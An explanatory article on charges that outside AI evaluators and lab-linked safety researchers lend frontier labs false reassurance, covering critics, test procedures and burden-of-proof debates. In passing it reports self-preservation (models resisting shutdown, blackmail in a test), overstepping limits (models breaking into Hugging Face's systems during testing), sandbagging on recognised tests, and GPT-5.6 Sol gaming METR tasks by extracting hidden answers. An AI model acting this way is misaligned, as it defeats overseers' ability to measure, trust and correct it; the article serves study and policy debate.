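# Safety-washing charges against outside AI evaluators and interpretability researchers who work with frontier labs

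## What is safety-washing, and who is accused of it?

Safety-washing, a term modelled on "greenwashing", means making an AI product, company or research programme look safer than the evidence warrants. People can contribute to it without meaning to deceive anyone. The dispute centres on frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and on outsiders who test these models or do safety research with the labs' help. Critics, including campaigners for a halt to frontier AI, say this outside work makes risky releases look responsible. The testers and researchers reply that working with the labs gives them access, information and some influence, and that without them the labs would work unwatched.

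### Where the word comes from

The environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake while saving on laundry. About thirty years later, writers on technology borrowed the suffix. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) took "ethics-washing" from a conference talk by Chris Marsden and applied it to companies and governments that offer ethical principles as an easy alternative to law. One of his examples was a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who stressed how ethically the company behaved while disclaiming responsibility for a scandal over the health data of 1.6 million people.

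The term reached AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm, by July 2022. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) proposed it on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field debates in public. A commenter there remembered hearing it among AI ethics people in 2018, so Scholl probably spread the term rather than inventing it. The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in California owned by the oil company Chevron, which spends little on its upkeep and, by one account, many millions advertising it. Scholl's AI example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every piece of software with a programming interface, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl expected more people to dress up their projects as safety work as AI safety attracted more money and attention.

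### Three charges under one word

People now use the word for at least three different complaints, and arguments often slide from one to another.

In the simplest form of safety-washing, a company exaggerates how safe it is. *Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists some ways to do this. A company can choose whichever approach to safety suits it, or build a safety team, feature it in the press and give it little power. The post warns that this confuses people about what matters and gives them a false sense of security. A company that wins public approval with a safety label also has less reason to do the expensive safety work.

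Critics accuse evaluators of the kind of safety-washing in which a lab lets an outside group test a model, and the fact that it was tested reassures people about things the test never measured. This can happen even if everything the company publishes is accurate. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says one of its aims is to "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards". That trust may be deserved, and the charge holds only where people trust the evaluations and safeguards more than the evidence supports.

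The last is relabelling, where research that mostly makes models more capable is presented as safety research. Scholl's software company is an example, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) raised the same suspicion about tests said to measure safety progress. Relabelling is easy because the two kinds of work are so closely connected. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) illustrated this by asking listeners to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace as two wings of one "fossil fuel community", going to the same parties.

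These complaints need different evidence. Showing that an evaluator's tests are rigorous doesn't answer the charge that labs use them as a badge of safety, because rigorous tests make the badge more convincing. Nor does a lab's misleading announcement prove that the evaluator did poor work.

### The accused

Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the lab that test its models or review its safety claims, get most of the criticism. Much of their work consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. Critics repeatedly name three of these organisations.

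METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It aims to judge whether developers are on track to lose control of their agents. It began by measuring what agents can do, from small code edits to autonomous research. More recently it has also studied whether agents act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone would notice. It relies on donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

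Apollo Research looks for misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. Its tests cover strategic deception, scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals) and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested).

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. It tests models from the main labs and uses what it learns to inform policy in the UK and abroad.

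Critics also accuse interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings, of lending the labs scientific respectability or improving their products. One critic describes the startup Goodfire as using interpretability "for capabilities", but a reply under the critic's essay calls that unfair because such work is only part of the company's business.

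The third group is safety researchers whom the labs pay or host. Some work on in-house safety teams, and others hold outside posts but depend on a lab for money or access to unreleased models. One commenter on *Beware safety-washing* complained that the mere existence of safety teams at the big companies had left people who fear AI catastrophe "far too placated". "Lab-adjacent" describes anyone formally outside a lab who relies on it for access or has ties to it through staff, money or social circle. Many evaluators fit that description too.

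### How a pre-release test runs

Outside evaluators depend on labs to volunteer access to their models, and the labs set the timing and confidentiality terms. Evaluators often get a snapshot of the model from before training and safety work are complete.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes the external testing of an Anthropic model in September 2025. The UK institute and Apollo both tested snapshots of the model through a connection that stored none of their content. They looked for signs of misalignment such as self-preservation, and the UK institute also changed key features of its test scenarios to see which ones drove the model's behaviour. Both groups sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings. Anthropic tried to reproduce these findings and compared them with its own investigations of the snapshots and the final version.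 The groups could publish independently, but only after Anthropic had reviewed the text and possibly removed parts of it. A lab's power to remove non-public information in this way is called a redaction right.

The lab then writes the system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The lab decides whether to release the model, and the evaluator has no vote.

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, sorts outsiders' work into three functions. In confirmation, the outsider checks the lab's own tests by rerunning them, reviewing the method, or examining the reasoning from results to conclusions. In robustness, the outsider applies its own methods, which can include trying to break the safeguards. In supplementation, the outsider provides extra expertise or staff, and the Forum concedes that this is less about evaluating safety claims. All three can appear in a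 system card as work with an external partner, so readers may mistake a consultant's help for an independent check.

Some testers told Axios in 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now sometimes get days for testing where they used to get weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers, and its usage caps stop them from running large evaluations before release.

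Evaluators themselves doubt that a check just before release is enough. METR argued in January 2025 that such checks are not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous before the public gets them. That view gained support in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wrote on X that a smart misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests.

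Some of the work has therefore moved inside the companies. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that agents working inside a lab go rogue. METR also reviews risk reports, in which a lab argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and proposes that outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims.

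### The accusers

The campaign groups all distrust what UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) calls the safety movement's insider approach of working with labs, research centres and think tanks to influence procedures and policy. They disagree on tactics, and to some extent on goals.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. It now has chapters around the world and a separate American organisation under Holly Elmore, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The group wants a treaty that stops the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, a level that frontier models passed long ago, until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) includes an international agency, like the one for atomic energy, with authority to approve large training runs and releases. PauseAI does not object to testing itself.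 It includes independent testing in the plan but warns against relying on it fully. *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?* reproduces Elmore's complaint that findings cannot replace advocacy and need policies and enforcement attached.

Stop AI wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024, when they split from PauseAI because its leaders would not allow illegal protest. Members have since blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence. Stop AI is the protest group most hostile to the AI safety field. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes a Stop AI protester jumping on stage at an effective altruism conference and calling the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the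 company's board, a murderer.

ControlAI lobbies lawmakers rather than holding demonstrations, and has persuaded members of both houses of the British parliament to sign a statement on AI's extinction risk. Its plan, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is first to design policies that would prevent superintelligence, then to inform everyone relevant in the democratic process about them. Gabriel Alfour, one of its advisers, wrote the fullest case against outside testing, *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* (2026). He names METR, Apollo and the UK institute, and urges their funders and staff to consider spending their money and time elsewhere.

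Academic critics ask for less. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) accepts that evaluations are valuable but argues that they cannot establish the upper limit of what a model can do, and so should not be the main way of ensuring safety. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, treat comparing AI evaluations to standards as a metaphor that helps legitimate particular governance solutions, and look to real standards for lessons. In his earlier criticism of ethics-washing, Wagner called for independent external oversight and a clear statement of what happens when a company's commitments conflict with the law, among other things.

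### From GPT-4 to embedded evaluators

- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 after tests by the group now called METR, which *Clarifying METR's auditing role* later describes as an informal pilot.
- November 2023: at the Bletchley summit in England, governments and leading AI companies endorse joint testing of new models.
- January 2025: METR publishes its case that testing before release is not enough.
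- September 2025: the UK institute and Apollo test Anthropic's snapshots for misalignment.
- January 2026: *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits with deep access to company information.
- March 2026: Alfour publishes the essay against evaluation regimes.
- May 2026: OpenAI publishes its advice on outside testing, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).
- October 2026: METR assesses how far AI is accelerating research at Anthropic.
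- Autumn 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with evaluators, amid doubts about independence that Huo (2026) notes in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and labs pledge to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with access close to an employee's.

### Why the charge does not depend on bad faith

Readers can be misled even if everyone involved is honest. An evaluator might spend a few days checking whether a model schemes in a handful of simulated settings, find little, and report exactly that. The lab might then quote the result correctly in its system card. A journalist or minister who reads that outside experts tested the model could still conclude that the experts think it safe, though they never said so. The UK institute states that its goal is not to designate any system as "safe", but a disclaimer in a methods document reaches far fewer people than a launch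 announcement.

Scholl made a similar point about the hotels. The towel notices probably do the environment a little good on balance, and some of the people who put them up surely care, but the same notices can also serve as cover. Alfour writes harshly but also places the problem in the structure, in shared staff, friends and career prospects, and says that the argument is not about whether any single person is independent.

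Because a charge of safety-washing doesn't require guilty intent, it is easy to make carelessly. One reader of *Beware safety-washing* observed that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the word might become a "bludgeon" against people who favour a different approach. The post's author agreed that this was a risk. Something similar had already happened with the older term "ethics washing". Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, found that critics of corporate ethics talk had begun to trivialise ethics itself. An accusation of safety-washing is worth answering only if it specifies who formed which false impression, and what the tests had shown.

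## Why do critics say that outside evaluation helps the labs?

Some critics say only that outside tests achieve little, because a bad result doesn't require anyone to act. Others think the tests do harm by making the labs look supervised when they aren't. Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to ControlAI, made this second argument most fully in his 2026 essay against evaluation regimes, and many people who care about AI safety argued with him in the comments. Pause advocates as a group are less hostile to testing than Alfour is, and some want more of it.

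### What pause advocates want from tests

In early 2025, when a new benchmark came out, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US made the milder complaint that findings can't replace advocacy. She said people had once hoped that test results would shock lawmakers into acting, or would give the safety cause credibility without the work of building public agreement. She thinks this can't work because most people know too little about frontier AI, and the legal system has too little experience with AI risks, for a finding's significance to be clear without explanation.

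Evaluators can accept most of this criticism. One reply to Elmore was that tests also help experts keep track of the state of AI, which is useful even if politicians ignore the results. She has been harshest toward people who join the labs. She commented "Sellout" when the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced a move to Anthropic in November 2025, according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*.

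PauseAI's own policy gives tests a large role. In *How AI Safety Evaluations & Benchmarks Can Aid in AI Governance*, the group asks governments to require standardised evaluations by law and agree on red lines, such as a model being able to copy itself to other machines or build a more powerful successor. If tests showed a model nearing a red line, governments would press a "Pause Button" to halt development worldwide. PauseAI objects that testing today is voluntary and patchy, and that it comes too late, since a model could cross either line inside a lab before the public sees it. The group also hopes a treaty would be easier to reach if several countries used the same benchmarks and red lines.

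In August 2025, PauseAI's British branch campaigned for Google to honour its promises on testing. Sixty parliamentarians signed its open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, titled *Dear Sir Demis* (2025). At a summit in Seoul the year before, Google had committed to safety tests before deployment, with input from "independent third-party evaluators" as appropriate, and to openness about the process. The letter accused the company of breaking the commitment by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without that openness. Campaigners who saw outside testing only as cover for the labs would have had less reason to write it. A commitment to testing can also work against a lab, in this case by giving campaigners a specific failure to take to parliament.

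ControlAI keeps more distance from the evaluators. Alfour says that the group sometimes cited their studies but now rarely mentions them. It has always relied more on the 2023 statement in which leading AI experts warned of extinction. For worrying experimental results, it tends to use a report by the research group Palisade on models that resist being shut down, or Anthropic's finding that models would resort to blackmail in a test. Since Anthropic's own staff produced the blackmail result, independence can't be Alfour's only criterion. He seems to value results that alarm people without needing much explanation.

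The permanent ban that Stop AI wants would leave few decisions for pre-release tests to inform, although its enforcers would still need a way to tell which systems it covered.

### Tests without rules

Alfour begins with Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), which explains why the group expects audits to do a lot to reduce catastrophic risk and lists its assumptions. The first two are that regulations require external, independent audits and that they require action after a worrying result. Alfour replies, "There is no such regulation." He adds that, as far as he knows, no outside evaluation had ever blocked, postponed or constrained a model before release. He concludes that until governments ban dangerous capabilities, the evaluators' work isn't worth much and takes attention away from getting the ban.

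Alfour's statement about regulation was too strong. Commenters pointed to the EU's AI Act, which has a code of practice that calls for external evaluation, and to state laws in California and New York. But they did not show that any of these rules stops a company from training or releasing a model with a particular dangerous capability, and his argument is about rules of that kind.

A better reply is that evaluation methods need to come before regulation. One commenter argued that legislators find it hard to pass a rule if nobody has worked out how to apply it, and that creating a broad agency to invent the details later takes more political will. Another thought that if competent evaluators already exist, a new law only has to make compulsory what the labs now do voluntarily. METR describes its role in much this way. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, its top priority is the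 science of evaluations, and it wants to produce protocols that a government, a lab's internal team or another third party could use. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave a similar reason when it invited proposals for better capability tests. It said that governments and regulators need reliable measurements, and it worried that the methods were not yet mature enough to provide them.

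If regulators will need good tests and those tests take years to develop, it makes sense to start before a law passes. But this is a bet that a law will pass and will require the kind of tests people have been building.

Alfour also doesn't address part of the Apollo reasoning he quotes. Apollo hoped that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would make governments and others grasp how serious the problem is, and might persuade them to propose regulation, including "generally slowing down AI progress". On that account, the tests help bring about regulation as well as depending on it. So Alfour's argument also needs Elmore's premise that findings alone don't persuade lawmakers to act. If she is right, Apollo's route to regulation is weak. If she is only partly right, and findings help once someone attaches a demand to them, then evaluators and campaigners need each other.

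In an "if-then commitment", a company or government promises in advance that if a test shows a certain dangerous capability, it will add specific safeguards or stop. In a February 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director called this an elegant use of dangerous-capability evaluations. The director said that much of the argument about AI policy comes down to disagreement about how soon to expect transformative AI, and that a conditional promise suits people who disagree about that. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed a strict version for developers. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers are told of the failure and pause their own related work.

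In 2026 a long-standing critic of the strategy declared it dead on LessWrong, writing, "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." The critic said that no company or country had really signed on and that the tests had never become clear enough to trigger anything. A defender admitted that political will had fallen well short and that some of the founding hopes now looked untenable, but thought the case for an immediate pause had done even worse. The defender argued that testing for dangerous capabilities and adding matching safeguards had changed how companies behave and had influenced California's SB 53 and the EU code. The critic pointed to other progress, such as the attempt in an earlier California bill, SB 1047, to make developers liable for harm, and proposals in Congress for a moratorium on data centres. Neither could show what would have happened if the field had put its effort elsewhere.

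Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wants METR to help keep the world from being taken by surprise, a goal that depends less on promises or laws. METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future systems are, looks for problems in the companies' safeguards that the companies have missed, and tries to make serious incidents more likely to become public. Some of this work is useful whatever the laws are. Alfour's argument is stronger against the theory that tests stop dangerous models, because a test can do that only if somebody has the power and the duty to act on it.

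### Who has to prove what?

Alfour's second argument is that evaluators reverse the burden of proof. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is, when the first systems that could do it might appear, and how to make such systems safe. Alfour thinks that in a field this unsettled, reasonable disagreement about extinction is enough to halt a research programme, and a company that wants to go on should have to prove, beyond a shadow of doubt, that it won't kill everyone. Evaluators, he says, let companies continue until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, which leaves charities and government agencies to provide the proof. He points out that even the UK institute disclaims any intention to certify a system as safe.

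One commenter answered that the public already had this burden before evaluators began their work. In common-law countries, people may do what no law forbids, so anyone who wants AI regulated has to persuade legislators. The commenter compared AI to medicines in the United States, where people could at first sell whatever they liked as a drug. Rules came in gradually, and in 1962, after a notorious disaster, the government required manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe and effective before they sold it. Alfour might still say that evaluators have made it more comfortable for the companies to leave the burden on the public.

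The medicines example suggests that testing a model doesn't concede that a company may build it. Drug companies run clinical trials under a rule that forbids them to sell a drug until the results are good enough, so running a trial doesn't concede that the drug may be sold. The same test could be used under a rule that allows the sale or one that forbids it. Who bears the burden of proof depends on what happens when the evidence is missing or unclear. If the company may go ahead, the public has to prove danger, but if the company has to wait, it has to prove safety.

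Several pause advocates see testing and a pause as compatible. One writer, who had set out the case for a pause together with PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, concluded that "evals or a pause is mostly a choice about timing", because a pause should follow when a test finds something dangerous. Under another proposal, governments would cap the computing power that anyone may use for training, and a few labs could exceed the cap only if they met strict safety requirements and tests showed that their earlier models behaved well. Other pause advocates, however, argue that a pause now needs fewer things to go right, because waiting for bad results works only if the tests detect the danger and people still care enough to stop.

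So Alfour's charge fails as a matter of logic, but it does better against the tests that evaluators can actually run. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argued that these tests can't establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so they yield only a lower bound. A lower bound is good evidence for someone who wants to prove danger, because the model did the dangerous thing in the test, but poor evidence for a company that has to prove that its model *can't* do it. A system of oversight that relies mainly on such tests will therefore put the burden of proof on the public in practice, whatever the evaluators believe. This seems a stronger argument for Alfour's conclusion than his own, which rests on what evaluators assume about the companies' right to proceed.

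*Declare and Justify* (2024) breaks the usual procedure into steps, which makes it easier to see where the burden lies:

1. Evaluators work out how a future AI system could cause harm.
2. They identify precursor capabilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones.
3. They design tasks that stand in for those precursors.
4. They try to get the model to do the tasks.
5. If a model ever succeeds, the developer stops until it has put sufficient precautions in place.

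Work continues unless a model succeeds on the tasks. The procedure also assumes that the precursor will appear far enough ahead of the dangerous capability, in both time and computing power, for someone to notice and stop.

Barnes gives an example of another assumption that can fail. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she described a model that reasons at length before it answers, recognises one of METR's tests from the internet, and deliberately does a mediocre job. She didn't think this was likely with the models of the time. But she worried that the test would give the same result whether the model was weak or dangerous, so anyone reassured by it would only be relying on what they already believed.

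*Declare and Justify* proposes that whoever relies on a test should state and justify the assumptions behind it. A law requiring companies to do this for each assumption would shift much of the burden to them without requiring anyone to give up testing. The risk reports that METR reviews are a step in this direction, though a lab that argues badly faces no automatic penalty.

Barnes shares more of Alfour's premises than a reader of his essay would expect. She told 80,000 Hours that she would expect the world to agree that getting AI's benefits sooner isn't worth a 1% or greater risk of destroying civilisation. She also wants checks to start well before a release. Ideally, before deciding whether to start a big training run, a developer would evaluate its strongest existing model, estimate how far that model is from the thresholds where it would need more safeguards, and ask whether those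 safeguards will be ready in time. That is close to asking the company to make its case first.

She also said that tests before release "could actually be bad" if they delay the release, a conclusion few pause advocates would like. Release is mostly reversible when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can withdraw it. Release also lets outside experts see the model and raise the alarm. A powerful model that stays inside the company may get no outside scrutiny at all.

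It's much less clear what would count as proof. *Reframing the burden of proof* argues that companies should have to show their models are safe. One reader agreed but disliked the comparison with the American drug regulator, which in that reader's view had often kept safe and effective medicines off the market, and suggested aviation as a better model. One proposal for the evidence is that a company should be able to explain fully, or nearly so, how its model reaches decisions. If no company can meet a standard like that, putting the burden on companies amounts to a ban for the time being, which Alfour would welcome. The same reader was "deeply sympathetic" to a pause on those grounds but thought it had poor prospects, and preferred to lay the groundwork for a strong regulator. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about politics, since they hardly differed on what testing concedes to the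 labs.

### Silence heard as reassurance

Alfour's third argument is that METR, Apollo and the UK institute all stress the importance of independent testing but hardly ever mention human extinction. He says lay people and officials take this silence as a neutral expert judgment that nothing is urgent. He also thinks the evaluators' independence is largely illusory.

As evidence that the three organisations are silent about extinction risk, Alfour searched their websites on Google for the word "extinction". He got no results for the UK institute, two for METR and one for Apollo. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) argued that most lay people and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI or of what it would take to prevent it. He sees the search results as part of a wider habit, complaining that most AI policy organisations act as if the hard part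 were persuading people, and so worry about looking respectable when they could just tell people about the risk.

The word count is weak evidence. METR's mission statement, which Alfour quotes, is about "catastrophic risks", and METR says elsewhere that it needs to be able to tell whether a system carries a significant risk of global catastrophe. Barnes has used blunter language for years. In her 2023 talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, she asked the audience to imagine that someone had built an AI that threatened humanity's existence, and to work out why. Either the builders wrongly thought it was safe, or they knew the risk but felt that someone else was about to do something worse. A reliable test would remove the first cause, and she hoped sufficiently concrete tests would help with the second.

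Still, the people at that talk, or listening to a three-hour podcast, mostly know about extinction risk already. A civil servant is more likely to read the institute's reports. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI. Its zero is the most significant of Alfour's three numbers because its readers include the officials he worries about. A government body may have its own reasons for choosing milder words, though, and Alfour gives no example of an official who took the missing word to mean there was no danger.

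METR is deliberately restrained. Barnes has described its strategy as "boring and neutral and straightforward", with the aim of explaining rather than persuading. She expects that politicians may one day want to act much more than they do now, and she wants a trusted source to exist when they do. If Alfour is right about how soon politicians need to act, METR is waiting too long.

One commenter on his essay objected to the neutrality itself. If an evaluator accurately tells someone who knows little about AI that a model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe, the listener may relax, then realize a few years later how serious the matter was and wish that somebody had pushed harder. The commenter suggested that it would be kinder to share mainly information that alerts people to the danger, but rightly conceded that this was not a solid basis for making decisions. An evaluator who published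 only alarming results would give people no reason to believe the next alarm, and officials with limited time need to know which dangers haven't arrived yet. The commenter is right, though, that a true statement can leave someone with a false picture. An evaluator can guard against that by saying, next to the reassuring result, what the test didn't cover and how soon a newer model might change the answer.

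### From a test to a release or a law

The critics' arguments add up to a causal claim. An outsider tests a model, the lab mentions the test when it releases the model, and officials or the public become less worried. As a result, a release goes ahead or a law fails, when the outcome would have been different if the outsider had not taken part.

Nobody disputes that the tests happen or that labs mention them. The system cards do so routinely.

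There is much less evidence for the claim that outside evaluation makes people relax. The best evidence comes from METR, which told the public, after "some confusion" about its role, that it had not "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude and was not providing meaningful oversight. Some people had evidently credited METR with more than it had done, but that doesn't show whether they worried less as a result. Alfour relies on his own conversations, in which lay people and many policymakers found it obvious that caution should come first, while people closer to the labs found it less obvious. That pattern may be real, but it may be partly because people who already think the risk is low are more likely to work near a lab.

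Abdu and Jacobs suggest how the reassurance might work on officials, since the comparison with standards can obscure important policy decisions. A test can measure how a model performs on certain tasks, but it can't determine how much risk a country should accept. A minister who treats the result as a verdict may never notice that this decision had to be made. The mechanism is plausible, but the argument still needs an example of an official who was misled this way.

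Some evidence suggests that evaluators can also help the labs without giving false reassurance, by drawing investment into AI. METR's best-known result, its time-horizon graph, plots the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. In *Measuring is not enough anymore*, someone who built one of METR's tasks looked at who had used the graph. The *New York Times* reported that both techno-optimists and worriers had seized on it. *The Atlantic* used it in an article on whether AI spending is a bubble. Partners at the venture firm Sequoia wrote in January 2026 that if there was "one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of agents on long tasks, citing METR. The task's builder concluded that the graph probably brought more investment into AI, and was "less proud" of having contributed.

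Sequoia's partners wanted a stake in the product because a trustworthy source had shown them that it was improving quickly, not because they were reassured about its safety. Other critics add that a new test gives labs a score to beat, so outsiders who build tests are doing some of the labs' work unpaid. Labs would get these benefits even if every evaluator warned of extinction, so this isn't safety-washing, which depends on people believing that a model is safer than it is.

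How much it helps is uncertain. The builder's argument that it attracts extra investment relies on Sequoia's prominence and on venture capitalists' tendency to copy each other. A reader objected that METR published the graph in March 2025, after several of the models on it had already come out, and that the trend reflects how capabilities grow with computing power and research, regardless of any chart. The reader added that *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people read as a warning, used the graph in its forecasts.

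Alfour asserts, but has not yet shown, that outside evaluation changes whether a model is released or a law is passed. He names no model that a lab would have held back without an outside test, and no bill that failed because a legislator pointed to one. His first argument, that no rule can stop a release, makes such a case harder to find, because a lab that no rule can stop doesn't need an evaluator's cover to go ahead. Cover is useful only against someone who could otherwise get in the way, such as a legislature considering a bill, a large customer, or an employee thinking of quitting.

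The LessWrong critic who declared if-then commitments dead makes a version of the charge that avoids this difficulty. The critic says that in 2024 and 2025, people in AI policy spent their time on evaluations and company commitments when they should have been telling lawmakers directly that AI could kill everyone. That would be harmful even if no official ever misread a test. But this argument is about how people spent their effort, and it would be just as true if the labs had never publicly mentioned an outside evaluator. Useful evidence for the claim about legitimacy would be a minister or legislator on record giving outside tests as a reason not to regulate, or a lab's internal messages showing that an evaluator's involvement settled an argument over a release.

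## Do companies claim more from outside tests than the tests support?

One well-documented false impression about outside testing goes back to the earliest tests. In early 2023 ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their public release. About a year later, many people who follow AI safety believed that METR had a standing role at the labs, and METR had to tell them it didn't.

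### Tests that people took for audits

METR clarified why its 2023 work should not be called an audit. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to report its findings to anyone outside the labs. Nobody formally expected those findings to influence the decision to release, and METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation.

In an online exchange about Anthropic's use of outside testers, a METR staff member wrote, "We also don't want to accidentally safety-wash". The staff member said people had the idea that METR officially oversaw all the labs and would speak up if anything really concerning was happening. METR was short of staff and couldn't promise thorough tests at short notice, but the staff member thought it would be misleading to say that Anthropic wanted more outside oversight and couldn't find anyone able to provide it. The staff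 member saw the labs' willingness to share access and information as the bigger bottleneck.

This is close to what Alfour describes, but the companies' part in it is hard to establish. METR didn't accuse any lab of calling the tests an audit. A lab could mention that the tests had happened and let readers assume they amounted to one.

### What the labs reported in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, reviewed the labs' public statements to see which let outsiders test models for dangerous capabilities before release. His answer for both OpenAI and Anthropic was "Currently nothing". Each had last shared a model with METR in the first half of 2023. Google DeepMind had given two Gemini models to outside groups, apparently including the UK institute, but only with the safety training in place. The testers also couldn't fine-tune the models (train them further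 on their own examples).

Stein-Perlman wanted testers to get somewhat deeper access than users. If a skilled team can't draw out a dangerous capability with the safeguards off, that is decent evidence that users won't be able to either. If the team fails with the safeguards on, the model may still have the capability.

The labs reported plenty of external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Stein-Perlman warned against treating this as a substitute for evaluation. Red-teaming generally meant that several subject experts each spent about ten hours with the model, without a fixed procedure, whereas an evaluation team runs standardised tests that took something like 10,000 hours to develop. A company could therefore truthfully say that outside experts had tested its model even if the testing was much smaller in scale than readers would suppose.

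Outside testing has grown a lot since then. METR lists its model evaluations by date in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The list shows no partnerships with developers between March 2023 and August 2024, and then eleven up to September 2026, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. It doesn't separate tests done before a release from tests done after.

In 2025 Stein-Perlman's blog examined the reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used their own test results to argue that their models weren't too dangerous, and concluded that the reports mostly didn't support this. Usually a company published strong scores without explaining why they indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still judged its models to be only on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological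 threats, and didn't say what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice biology tests without saying how human experts would have scored.

The blog also suspected that the companies weren't getting the best performance out of their models. On some tasks from an AI research benchmark, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the previous version. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable. Meta's models scored 5% on one set of cyber tests, but other researchers reran the tests with better methods and got 100%.

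These criticisms were all about the companies' own tests. The blog's only comment on outside evaluations was that they sometimes suggested stronger capabilities than the in-house ones did, which is a reason to want more of them. Poorly supported safety claims are also common well beyond the frontier labs. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims from model documents on Hugging Face and reports from the HELM benchmarking project, and found that the evidence supported 38.1% of all the claims well and 26.3% of the safety claims well.

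The labs changed their position on biology later in 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and began to rely on safeguards to prevent misuse, so they no longer had to show that those models were too weak to help a bioterrorist. They still argue that their models are too weak to automate AI research and speed it up dangerously, and METR's recent tests mostly concern that claim.

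### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI rates its models against its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels of danger, High and Critical. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026), the company said that none of the new models reached even the High level for AI self-improvement. It relied on five of its own tests, such as fixing real bugs from its research experiments.

METR's report on the flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared the same day and reached a weaker conclusion. METR (2026) didn't believe that the model met the Critical threshold, and gave no view on High. METR had tried to measure Sol's time horizon, in this case the length of software task that the model completes half the time. But METR detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate then depended on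 how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, though seven months earlier it had been able to place GPT-5.1-Codex-Max between 75 and 350 minutes. The difficulty extends beyond one model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

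METR still thought that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. That is reasonable, but it means METR's conclusion was partly an interpretation of OpenAI's own data.

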